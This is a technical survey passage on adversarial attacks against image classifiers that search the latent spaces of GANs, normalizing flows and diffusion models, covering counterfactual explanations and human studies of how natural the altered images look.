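Searching through a generator saves queries on only some networks. On the undefended network, Dolatabadi and colleagues' attack needed 992 queries on average, about twice as many as two black-box attacks that work on pixels (459 and 524). It needed fewer than both on two of the three adversarially trained networks, and fewer than one of them on the third.

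An attacker can train a generator once and reuse it for many images and targets. Khine and colleagues used a single autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, to attack classifiers of objects, places and faces.

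## How a latent-space step differs from an input-space step

An input-gradient attack and a latent-space attack can produce very different images even when they start from the same image and raise the same loss on the same classifier. Most of this difference follows from the chain rule.

### What the generator does to the gradient

Suppose a generator g turns a code of k numbers into an image of n pixel values. Its Jacobian J, at a given code z, is a matrix with n rows and k columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel value i changes as the jth code number increases. Each column is therefore an image-sized pattern, such as the change in a digit as its stroke thickens. For a small change ζ in the code,

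g(z + ζ) ≈ g(z) + Jζ

so a small latent step moves the image along a combination of these patterns, which are tangent to the generator's surface.

Write v for the input gradient ∇ₓL. A plain gradient step of size α in the input space moves the image by αv. In the latent space, the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the code. By the chain rule this is Jᵀv, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of Jᵀv is the dot product of v with one pattern. The attacker changes the code by αJᵀv, and decoding the new code brings in a second factor of J:

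- Input-space step: the image moves by αv.
- Latent-space step: the image moves by αJJᵀv, to first order.

Any part of v perpendicular to every pattern has a dot product of zero with all of them, so it contributes nothing. The result is a combination of the patterns, so it is tangent to the surface.

JJᵀ also reweights the tangent part. At any code, each of a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in the input space has a matching direction in the latent space. A unit step along the ith latent direction moves the image by σᵢ along uᵢ, where σᵢ is the ith singular value of J. JJᵀ multiplies the part of v along uᵢ by σᵢ². One factor of σᵢ arises because a code change that barely alters the image also barely alters the loss. The other arises because decoding that code change moves the image only a little.

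A latent-space search gives more weight to the directions in which the generator's images vary most. The on-manifold PGD that Shamir and colleagues tested weights all tangent directions equally, however little the images vary along them.

For an autoencoder or a GAN, k is usually far below n, so JJᵀ removes most directions completely. A normalizing flow has k = n and an invertible J, so JJᵀ removes none. Whether a flow keeps a search near the data depends on how small J's singular values are in the directions normal to the data manifold.

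### An example with two pixels

In a simple example, an image has two pixel values and the generator is g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01 z₂). If the codes come from a standard Gaussian, the images lie close to the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of 1 along it and 0.01 across it. The classifier's output is linear with gradient (1, 10), so it is ten times as steep across the axis as along it. Training often leaves the gradient with a large component perpendicular to the data. The attacker wants to raise the output by 1.

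The shortest change that does this is the gradient divided by its squared length. In the input space, the squared length is 1 + 100 = 101. In the latent space, the gradient is Jᵀ(1, 10) = (1, 0.1), with a squared length of 1.01.

| | Change in the image | Its length | Change in the code | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest input-space step | (0.0099, 0.0990) | 0.0995 | (0.0099, 9.90) | 9.9 |
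| Shortest latent-space step | (0.990, 0.00099) | 0.990 | (0.990, 0.0990) | 0.995 |

Each attack's step is about ten times smaller than the other's when measured in its own space. The input-space step hardly changes the picture, but it requires a code almost ten standard deviations from the original, which would practically never be sampled. The latent-space step changes the code by an ordinary amount but greatly changes the picture.

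If the attack is limited to an input-space ball of radius 0.1, only the first step is allowed, and if it is limited to a latent ball of radius 1, only the second is. In the input space, that latent ball is a flat ellipse that extends 1 along the data and 0.01 across them. To first order, a latent-space attack is therefore an input-space attack with a differently shaped limit.

The shape depends on the units of the code. If we measured the second code number in units a hundred times larger, g would become the identity and the two attacks would coincide, although the generator could still produce the same images. Training fixes the units, because a flow has to turn a standard Gaussian into the data. A direction in which the data vary by only 0.01 should therefore get a singular value of about 0.01.

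### Theorems for thin data

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) tried to prove this in general. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, such as a normalizing flow. They assume the data fill a thin layer of thickness δ around a manifold. They measure the flow's quality by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over real data, where p is the density of the data and q is the flow's density. The divergence is 0 for a perfect flow.

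Their first theorem concerns flows whose divergence is below some ε < 1. As δ goes to 0, the factor by which JJᵀ multiplies the gradient also goes to 0 in every normal direction. The proof has three steps:

1. Because ln(1/a) ≥ 1 − a, a divergence below ε means that more than 1 − ε of the flow's images fall inside the layer.
2. The codes of those images must therefore hold more than 1 − ε of the Gaussian's probability. A Gaussian's density has a maximum, so these codes fill at least some fixed volume, however thin the layer is.
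3. The map from images to codes must then stretch the layer's thickness more and more as δ shrinks. The generator runs the other way, so it squeezes by the same factor.

The volume in the second step determines only the product of the stretching factors. To conclude that the flow squeezes every normal direction, one must also rule out flows that leave some directions unchanged and crumple the layer until it fills the space. A limit on how sharply the flow can bend would rule out such flows.

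A divergence below 1 is also far out of reach for real images. A 64 by 64 colour photograph has 12,288 values, so a flow just 0.01 bits per value short of perfect would have a divergence of about 85. That guarantees only that a fraction e⁻⁸⁵ of its images lie in the layer. The measured singular values are better evidence, because in the flows that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on images, J had a few large singular values and many small ones.

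The second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, and needs stronger assumptions. The generator's surface must contain the whole data manifold and extend beyond it in each normal direction that the generator can reach. A line straight across the layer in such a direction is shorter than δ in the input space, but the codes along it trace a path of length ℓ in the latent space. JJᵀ therefore multiplies the normal part of the gradient by less than about (δ/ℓ)². With δ = 0.01 and ℓ = 1, this bound is about one ten-thousandth, as in the two-pixel example.

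Real generators often violate the first assumption. For example, one of the GANs in the paper couldn't properly reproduce a photograph of a person whose arm was visible.

### Distances on a helix and on photographs

For a case in which they knew the manifold exactly, Dombrowski and colleagues used a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three dimensions:

x₃ uniform between −4 and 4, x₂ = cos x₃, x₁ = sin x₃

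The upper half of the helix was one class and the lower half the other. They trained a flow on the curve and a small network to classify the points, then ran 1,000 successful searches in input space and 1,000 in latent space. The median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for the input-space searches and 0.01 for the latent-space ones. The helix has a radius of only 1, so the input-space searches ended far from the data, whereas on photographs they stop a faint perturbation away.

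Both searches ran on images until the classifier gave the target class a confidence of 0.99. The images came from MNIST, CelebA (celebrity faces), CheXpert (chest X-rays), and video of a shopping mall. For the mall frames, a network estimated the number of pedestrians instead of a class. The table gives the average L2 distance between the altered image and its original in both input space and latent space.

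| Intended change | Input distance, input search | Input distance, latent search | Latent distance, input search | Latent distance, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 2.54 | 4.82 | 41.9 | 35.3 |
| Not blond to blond | 2.84 | 19.1 | 474 | 138 |
| Healthy to enlarged heart | 1.59 | 13.7 | 356 | 64.9 |
| Fewer pedestrians | 1.34 | 11.0 | 161 | 78.6 |
| More pedestrians | 1.33 | 15.9 | 143 | 117 |

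The pattern of the two-pixel example holds in every row, though only weakly for digits. An altered 4 from the input-space search was nearly the same picture as its original, but in the latent space it was almost as far from that original (41.9) as from all the other 4s on average (42.1).

The latent-space searches closed the gap at the top of the 4, lightened the hair while leaving the face mostly alone, and brightened the middle of the X-ray so that the heart looked larger. The input-space searches added faint noise. To check whether the class had really changed, Dombrowski and colleagues reconstructed each altered image with two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and one only on the original class. They then divided the first autoencoder's error by the second's, so a ratio below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder did better. For faces, the ratio was 1.160 before any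 change, 1.144 after the input-space search and 0.807 after the latent-space search. For digits, the latent-space search only reached 1.056, so the autoencoder for 4s still reconstructed its 9s slightly better on average.

Separately trained classifiers also assigned the new label more often after a latent-space search than after an input-space search. In the mall videos, a second network still counted the pedestrians correctly after the input-space search had fooled the first one.

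Following the gradient matters more when the latent code is long. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Dombrowski and colleagues ran Zhao and colleagues' random search on the same flow for faces, whose codes have as many dimensions as the images. The search took a median of 15 minutes per image and succeeded on only 438 of 500.

### Explaining a classifier or fooling it

Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to produce counterfactual explanations, not attacks. These explanations describe how an input would have to change for the classifier to label it differently. For example, someone refused a loan might want to know the smallest change in their finances that would have got it approved.

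Searching a latent space for a counterfactual explanation involves largely the same mathematics as an attack. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares Zhao and colleagues' attack with C-CHVAE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space for counterfactual explanations. C-CHVAE can hold protected features, such as a person's age, fixed. If no features are protected and both methods use the same generator and inverter, they solve the same problem, which is to find the smallest change to the latent code that changes the prediction.

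Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same overlap in the input space. For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b and a target score s, a standard counterfactual method that penalises squared distance with weight λ changes the input by

(s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

As λ goes to 0 and with s = 0, this becomes −f(x) · w/‖w‖², which is exactly the step taken by DeepFool, a well-known input-gradient attack. (The paper gives a different value of λ for exact equality, but its own formula reaches the target score only as λ goes to 0.)

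Whether the result is an explanation or an attack depends on its true class, which neither objective includes. If a 4 has become a real 9, the image shows what the classifier treats as the difference between the two digits. If people still read it as a 4, it is an on-manifold adversarial example. An attacker should therefore usually count agreement from a second classifier as a failure, although Dombrowski and colleagues count it as a success.

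An altered input can both fool a classifier and explain its behavior. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a classifier can tell them apart by size alone. If a square is enlarged until the classifier calls it a circle, the classifier is wrong, because the shape is still a square. The enlarged square is also a very good explanation, because it exposes the classifier's reliance on size. But a generator trained on the same data has no examples of large squares to learn from. If it reproduces the data faithfully, the latent-space search will have to turn the square into a circle, and the result won't reveal the reliance on size. Finding the explanation therefore depends on the generator being able to go a little beyond its training data.

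Researchers disagree about whether any general rule can distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument back to Wachter and colleagues, who formulated counterfactual explanations as an optimisation problem in 2017 and conceded that adversarial examples are "counterfactuals by another name". Wachter and colleagues suggested that attacks differ because they use distances that favour many tiny changes and because their results fall outside the range of possible inputs. Browne and Swift replied in 2020 that neither test settles the matter, which they said depends on whether the change means anything to a person.

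Zaher and colleagues agree with this reply that on-manifold adversarial examples are possible inputs, and that the second test therefore fails. But they think the right distance could still work.

### Searches that avoid sparse data

The shape of the generator's surface could provide a better distance. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) argue that a latent-space search can enter regions with no training data, where the generator has to extrapolate. They built a wavy surface in three dimensions, cut a hole in the middle of the data, and trained a normalizing flow on the rest. Plain gradient searches in the flow's latent space went through the hole. Every input has a code in a flow, so training can make outputs in the gap rare but can't rule them out. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorems don't solve this problem, because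 they cover leaving a thin layer sideways, not gaps within it.

Pegios and colleagues' remedy is a Riemannian metric, a rule that sets the length of a small step separately at each point. Their generator is an autoencoder that returns an average output μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which they design to grow rapidly away from the training codes. The squared length of a small code change ζ is then ζᵀMζ, with

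M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of μ and σ. The first term measures how much the output changes. The second makes a step expensive if it runs into sparse data. The search moves along M⁻¹ times the latent gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, so it can still cross a gap but prefers to go round. A second version measures change in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of in the raw input.

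One test used census records and a classifier that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. After 150 steps, the results of the ordinary latent search were on average 0.41 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.05 for either Riemannian search. All three searches changed the prediction for at least 97% of people, but the Riemannian searches were slower. After 50 steps, they had changed it for only about 70%, compared with 99% for the ordinary search. Adding a simple constraint during the search removed much of the difference in distance, with averages of 0.14 for the ordinary search and 0.09 for the Riemannian ones.

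The uncertainty term is essential. Without it, M is just JᵀJ, and the search moves the image along

J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀv

which is the projection of the input gradient onto the tangent plane. This is Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold PGD again, without the σᵢ² weighting that made an ordinary latent search avoid faint directions. In the two-pixel example the tangent plane is the whole input space, so the projection changes nothing, and the search heads off along (1, 10) exactly as an input-space attack would. Correcting the latent space for pixel distance can therefore undo the very thing that kept the search on the data.

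### When latent searches still find adversarial examples

Zaher and colleagues found that the existing latent searches mostly fail as explanations on large photographs. They used StyleGAN2, with classifiers for animals, faces and plant leaves, and compared

- REVISE, a 2019 method that adds a penalty on pixel distance to a latent search,
- the plain latent search of Dombrowski and colleagues,
- the two Riemannian searches, and
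- their own method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, or PCG.

PCG measures distance with a second network, a ResNet-50 made robust by adversarial training. If hₖ(x) is the activity of the network's kth chosen layer and J_hₖ is its Jacobian, the metric on images is

G(x) = Σₖ wₖ J_hₖ(x)ᵀ J_hₖ(x)

where wₖ adjusts for the size of the layer. A change counts as large if it alters these features a lot. Since robust networks react less to faint speckle, a short path under this metric should look like a gradual change of content.

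The search optimises a path of codes instead of a single code. It starts with a path from the original image to a real image of the target class, such as from a cat to a dog, and shortens it under the metric while holding both ends fixed. Then it lets the far end move and adds the classification loss, with a weight that starts small and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, it cuts the path back to the point nearest the original that the classifier still labels as a dog, so the end of the path gradually approaches the cat.

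The table gives the results for animals. The semantic margin compares each altered image with the training images, using the features of a different robust network. It is positive if the image is nearer to its closest neighbours in the target class than to its closest neighbours in other classes.

| Search | Label changed | Pixel distance (L2) | Distance in robust features | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
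| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 2.70 | −0.48 |
| Plain latent search | 92% | 1.49 | 2.90 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixel distance | 96% | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

All five searches nearly always changed the label, but in the first four the image moved barely or not at all towards the new class. An image labelled "dog" that still lies among the cats is an adversarial example, even if a generator generated it. As in the two-pixel example, a step that is small in pixels can be large by another measure. REVISE penalises pixel distance and has the smallest pixel distance, but its distance in robust features is almost nine times PCG's.

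Zaher and colleagues describe the failures of REVISE and the plain search as off-manifold, and many of the Riemannian searches' failures as on-manifold. They base this largely on how example images look, such as a leaf with an unnatural spike or a face stretched under the chin. All of these images lie on the generator's surface, so "off-manifold" here describes images where the surface itself differs from real photographs.

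The comparison with the Riemannian searches is less fair than it looks. StyleGAN2 has no uncertainty output, so Zaher and colleagues wrote their own version of the method without the uncertainty term. The version they tested on pixel distance was in effect the projected gradient, so its collapse is weak evidence about a search that does penalise sparse data.

PCG's advantage may also come partly from its starting point. It starts from a real dog image and moves back towards the cat, while the other searches start from the cat and move away until the label changes. The main comparison varies the starting point and the metric together, so it can't separate their effects. The choice of dog matters little. Over 15 runs with different dogs, the LPIPS distance between final images was about a fifth of that between two random dogs. The size of PCG's advantage is less certain, because a later table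 reports 0.42 instead of 0.74 for what appears to be the same set-up. The scores also come from robust networks, which PCG's metric favours by design, and there are no human judgements to check them against.

Another of their experiments suggests that the classifier is the main cause of the collapse. They ran the plain latent search on an adversarially trained classifier, and the average LPIPS distance from the originals fell from 0.89 to 0.41, compared with 0.23 for PCG on a standard classifier. The Fréchet Inception Distance, computed with a robust network, fell from 39.7 to 16.6, compared with 9.4 for PCG. Changing the classifier thus closed about three quarters of the gap to PCG on both measures, without any new metric. JJᵀ removes the part of the gradient normal to the surface, but it can't correct a classifier that is also too steep in some directions along the surface.

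PCG avoids this by steering away from changes that are large when measured with a robust network. The resulting pictures are easier for people to understand, but they are supposed to explain a standard classifier, and standard classifiers respond to faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of those patterns predict the true class. A method that filters them out will produce a convincing picture of a dog but omit part of the reason the classifier labels it a dog.

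## Attacks through diffusion models and how people judge them

Most recent attacks of this kind on photographs use a diffusion model instead of a GAN. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise to real images in many small steps until nothing of the image remains. After t steps, the noisy version of an image x₀ is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 as t increases. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Many models work in the compressed latent space of an autoencoder and decode only the final result. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, compresses a 256 by 256 colour image from 196,608 pixel values to a code of 4,096 numbers.

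DDIM removes the noise without adding randomness, so it can also be run approximately in reverse to turn a photograph back into noise. This means that, as with a normalizing flow, even inputs that look nothing like a photograph have codes.

### Four places to search

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. The four methods below leave the trained diffusion model unchanged and differ in where they apply the search.

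*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffAttack, which takes a photograph part of the way back to noise and alters the resulting code. It divides denoising into 20 steps, runs the last five in reverse to get the code, and adjusts it by gradient descent for 30 rounds. In each round, it denoises and decodes the code, then backpropagates the classifier's loss through the whole chain.

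Two more terms in the loss use the diffusion model's attention maps. One spreads the model's attention evenly over the picture instead of concentrating it on the labelled object. This is meant to make the attack work on other classifiers too, but in a test with Inception-v3 as the source network, it lowered the average accuracy of the other networks only from 66.5% to 65.4%. The other term preserves the layout of the scene. Going further back towards noise gives the search more freedom but damages the picture. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) was 66.7 with five reversed steps and 97.9 with ten.

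**The guidance during denoising.** Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, generate new images instead of altering photographs. They ask the diffusion model for an image of class y, and after each denoising step they push the result towards a wrong class yₐ:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the classifier's probability, σₜ² is the variance of the noise at that step, and s sets the strength of the push. The push has little effect in the early steps, because an ordinary classifier doesn't work on images that are mostly noise. They then use the classifier's gradient at the finished image to adjust the starting noise, and run the whole process again. On ImageNet they do this five times. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes a later attack that also adds a classifier gradient at every step, and can preserve the content of a reference photograph.

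**A purification step inside PGD.** A diffusion model can clean an image by adding a moderate amount of noise and then removing it, which tends to remove faint adversarial patterns too. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, put this purifier, S, between the image and the classifier:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, S(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

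Their attack, Diff-PGD, is otherwise ordinary PGD. By the chain rule, any pattern that S removes completely contributes nothing to the gradient. The attack produces two images. The first, x, stays inside the norm ball, but the sign function moves its pixels in equal steps, so it can leave the data manifold. The second, S(x), should look more natural but has no fixed limit on its distance from the original. Backpropagating through the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Xue and colleagues use a shortened schedule, with four steps in one example.

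**The autoencoder's code alone.** The Latent Transfer Attack, or LTA, doesn't use the denoising network at all. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, encode a photograph x with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and adjust the code z for 150 steps to minimise

−E[L(f(T(D(z))), y)] + λ · mean of max(0, |D(z) − x| − ε)

D is the decoder, and T randomly resizes and crops the image, which makes the attack less dependent on how a classifier prepares its input. The second term penalises but doesn't forbid pixel changes larger than ε, which is set at 16/255. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs its change to the code. *Latent Magic* (2023) had already described attacks that search this autoencoder's latent space.

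### Success, transfer and cost

Three of the papers attacked a ResNet-50 and then tested the same images on ViT-B, a vision transformer with a very different design. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong. FID values are comparable only within a paper.

| Tested by | Attack | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, ViT-B | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | S²I-FGSM (pixels) | 100% | 36.1% | 79.8 | – |
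| | DiffAttack | 96.3% | 51.2% | 62.6 | – |
| Dai and colleagues | AutoAttack (pixels) | 95.1% | 9.3% | 26.5 | 0.5 |
| | DiffAttack | 92.8% | 17.4% | 20.5 | 28.2 |
| | AdvDiff | 99.8% | 17.8% | 16.2 | 9.2 |
| | AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 36.0% | 22.8 | 9.6 |
| Shaar and colleagues | GI-FGSM (pixels) | 100% | 15.7% | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| | BFA (pixels) | 98.1% | 49.5% | 111.2 | 2.2 |
| | DiffAttack | 92.7% | 29.4% | 49.0 | 68.4 |
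| | LTA | 100% | 71.3% | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Chen and colleagues' figures include the 6% to 7% of images that these networks already get wrong without an attack.

Attacks on pixels almost always succeed against the source network and can take as little as half a second. DiffAttack is much slower and less reliable. With Inception-v3 as the source, it left the network's accuracy at 13.9%, while all five of the pixel attacks that Chen and colleagues tested for transfer reduced it to 0.2% or less.

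The case for diffusion models therefore rests on transfer and appearance. The evidence on transfer varies widely. DiffAttack's error rate on ViT-B is 51.2% in one paper, 29.4% in another and 17.4% in a third, although Dai and colleagues ran it on generated images instead of photographs. Chen and colleagues used six source networks and averaged the results over all the other networks. DiffAttack transferred better than every pixel attack from four of the six sources, but worse than some pixel attacks when the source was Inception-v3 or ConvNeXt. Xue and colleagues also report that Diff-PGD transfers better than ordinary PGD.

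AdvDiff transfers poorly when it pushes images towards one particular wrong class. On ResNet-152, a deeper network from the same family as the source network, this version had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 32.5% for AutoAttack. The untargeted version, which instead lowers the probability of the correct class, reached 52.0%, but its images had a worse FID.

Dai and colleagues also report that AutoAttack's images have a structural similarity (SSIM) of only 0.21, where 1 means identical to the reference. Such a low value is hard to believe for a perturbation of at most 8/255. Shaar and colleagues measured 0.69 to 0.76 for pixel attacks with twice that radius. Dai and colleagues probably did not compare the attacks under equal conditions.

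LTA transfers much better than its competitors, but it also changes the images more. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is higher when the change is smaller, and an image that stays within 16/255 of the original at every pixel must have a PSNR of at least 24 decibels. The pixel attacks in Shaar and colleagues' comparison averaged 25.0 to 27.0 decibels, and LTA averaged 22.3. That is a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps, so the typical LTA image exceeds the limit of 16. Encoding and decoding a photograph alone changes it by about 13 steps.

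LTA's average success was 98.4% with VGG-16 as the source, compared with 79.3% for the best alternative. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to VGG's simpler and more general features. But these images had an average PSNR of 18.8, a change of about 29 steps, so a simpler explanation is that the perturbations were larger.

Their other experiments fit this explanation. Varying the supposed limit from 4/255 to 32/255 left the average success rate almost unchanged, at 89.5% to 89.9%, so the penalty hardly constrains the search. Blurring the changes to the code, without the other additions, raised the PSNR from 19.9 to 23.0 and lowered the success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. Shaar and colleagues found that LTA's perturbations are unusually smooth, with most of their energy in low frequencies, and argue that this smoothness is why the perturbations transfer. Smoothness may well help, but a fair test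 would compare perturbations of the same size.

The same caution applies to LTA's results against defences. LTA succeeded on 70.8% of images, averaged over five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best pixel attack.

Chen and colleagues base their claim about purification on gains in accuracy. They report that purifying the images with a diffusion model raised Inception-v3's accuracy by only 13.9 percentage points after DiffAttack, compared with 21.5 points after PI-FGSM, a pixel attack. But PI-FGSM had reduced accuracy to zero, and it still did more damage after purification, when the network correctly classified 21.5% of PI-FGSM's images and 27.8% of DiffAttack's.

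### Asking people

Shaar and colleagues showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. People called 91.5% of the clean photographs original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.2% of GI-FGSM's and 19.0% of LTA's. LTA's smooth changes were therefore about as easy to notice as GI-FGSM's ordinary pixel noise. Like the pilot studies by Zhao and colleagues, this study was too small to support firm conclusions.

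In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with 346 people recruited online. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from a single attack, in random order, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study used six further images to check whether participants were paying attention.

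The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that each showed one kind of object and had no watermarks or other visible editing. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which usually takes larger changes to fool than an ordinary network does.

Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region with colours taken from real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. ACA moves the image's code along a low-dimensional surface in the latent space, and AdvPP samples images that are likely to both fool the classifier and keep the original's meaning.

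| Attack | Method | Participants | Success rate | Rating, adversarial | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
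| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

People noticed the changes made by all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat adversarial and real images as equivalent if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.2. They used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The smallest difference for any attack was 1.11, more than five times the limit.

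The diffusion-based attacks looked more natural on average, with a mean gap of 1.8 compared with 2.4 for the colour-based ones. But individual attacks differed more than the two groups did. SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, did better than DiffAttack and about as well as ACA.

The attacks also produced different faults. DiffAttack left textures unnaturally smooth and garbled any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced effectively new pictures, with the main object drawn in an abstract way and little detail behind it. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies also trusted the real photographs less and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19, which suggests they found the task harder.

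AdvPP's good result should be read with care because people rated only images that had fooled the classifier, and AdvPP succeeded on just 241 of the 2,966 photographs. These were probably the easiest to attack and needed the smallest changes. NCF succeeded on more than 2,700, so its ratings include many difficult cases. The table from Fazlija and colleagues suggests a trade-off between success and naturalness, although they conclude that the two are unrelated. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and image rating is −0.83, though six attacks are too few to be sure. They also tested a seventh attack, built to transfer with small changes. It succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs and had the smallest gap, 1.01.

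The robust target probably explains some of the difference from Shaar and colleagues' small study, in which DiffAttack only had to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 and people called most of its images original. How natural an attack's images look can depend on the classifier it targets, so anyone who calls the changes imperceptible needs to say which classifier was attacked.

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats the trade-off between visual consistency and attack success as a basic part of the problem, and proposes optimising the two goals in separate stages.

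### Why quality scores disagree with people

When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic quality scores, they got nearly the opposite of the human ranking. NCF, which people found the least natural, came first. AdvPP came second to last and ACA last.

One of the eight is a Fréchet distance, which works like FID but uses features from DINOv2, a more recent network. It summarizes two sets of images by the mean and covariance of their features, then measures the distance between the summaries. NCF scored best, at 147, and AdvPP worst, at 1,865.

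Much of this may come from the number of images. A covariance estimated from a few hundred images is unreliable, and the error makes the distance too large. NCF's score came from about 2,735 images, SemanticAdv's 1,329 from about 421, and AdvPP's from 241. The few photographs that AdvPP successfully altered may also show different objects from the full set, which would increase the distance even if every picture looked perfect. Separating these effects from image quality would require comparing equal numbers of images made from the same photographs.

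The disagreement has other causes too. Networks like DINOv2 usually learn from randomly recoloured copies of each image, so a garish tint that a person sees at once may have little effect on their output. Some scores also rely on a classifier, which the attack may fool. Dai and colleagues noticed this with the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier recognises the generated images confidently. The score fell by 10% for AdvDiff and by 45% for the untargeted version, which transfers better. Part of the 45% fall may be due to the classifier's mistakes rather than worse images.

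Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid the problem of sample size, but participants judged whether a picture looked real by itself, without needing to see the original. A picture can differ greatly from the original and still look real, or differ slightly and look fake. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such scores. The best overall, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation with people's ratings above 0.3, and for cAdv it was close to zero.

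They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images on the same scale. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from the colour-based attacks and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It therefore detected crude changes but missed many that the participants noticed.

### On the surface, natural, and still the same class

Stable Diffusion's decoder produces every LTA image, so each one lies on the surface that the decoder can reach. People still recognised about four in five as modified. As with Khine and colleagues' autoencoder, the decoder doesn't necessarily turn every code into a realistic image. In ordinary image generation, the denoising network moves the code towards plausible values before the decoder receives it. LTA doesn't use that network, while DiffAttack passes its altered codes through the last few denoising steps. This may be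 why people found DiffAttack's images more natural in Shaar and colleagues' study, even though both methods use the same kind of autoencoder.

A natural-looking image can also have changed class. AdvDiff uses the same formula as classifier guidance, a method for making a diffusion model generate a chosen class. Conditioning the model on class y pushes the image towards y, while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards yₐ. If the gradient has the stronger effect, the result may be a good picture of yₐ, which the classifier has labelled correctly.

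Dai and colleagues checked for this by showing 20 people 50 generated MNIST digits from each of two attacks. People said the digit had changed class in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff, and in 425 of 1,000 for a search through a GAN's latent space. The GAN attack's reported success rate against ordinary MNIST classifiers was 86% to 89%, so in a large part of those successes the classifier may have correctly labelled a digit that had changed class. Dai and colleagues suggest that a GAN's small latent space makes such changes more likely, because a slight move in it can alter the whole content of the picture.

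ACA raises the same doubt for photographs. *SCA* (2024) reports an average PSNR of 11.0 for ACA's images, which corresponds to a change of about 72 brightness steps out of 255. ACA also transfers far better than the other attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study. Of the ACA images that people rated, 53% fooled all four of the additional networks tested, compared with 17% for DiffAttack and 4% for NCF. These images may exploit a weakness that all the networks share, or the object in them may no longer be recognisable. Fazlija and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image to which people would still give the original label, but they asked participants only how real each image looked, not what it showed.

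## Experiments in which the data manifold is known

Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs. When a latent-space attack on one succeeds, the altered image may be off the manifold, and people may disagree about what it shows. Several groups have avoided both problems by generating their data from a formula, which lets them check whether an altered input is still on the manifold and which class it belongs to.

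### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

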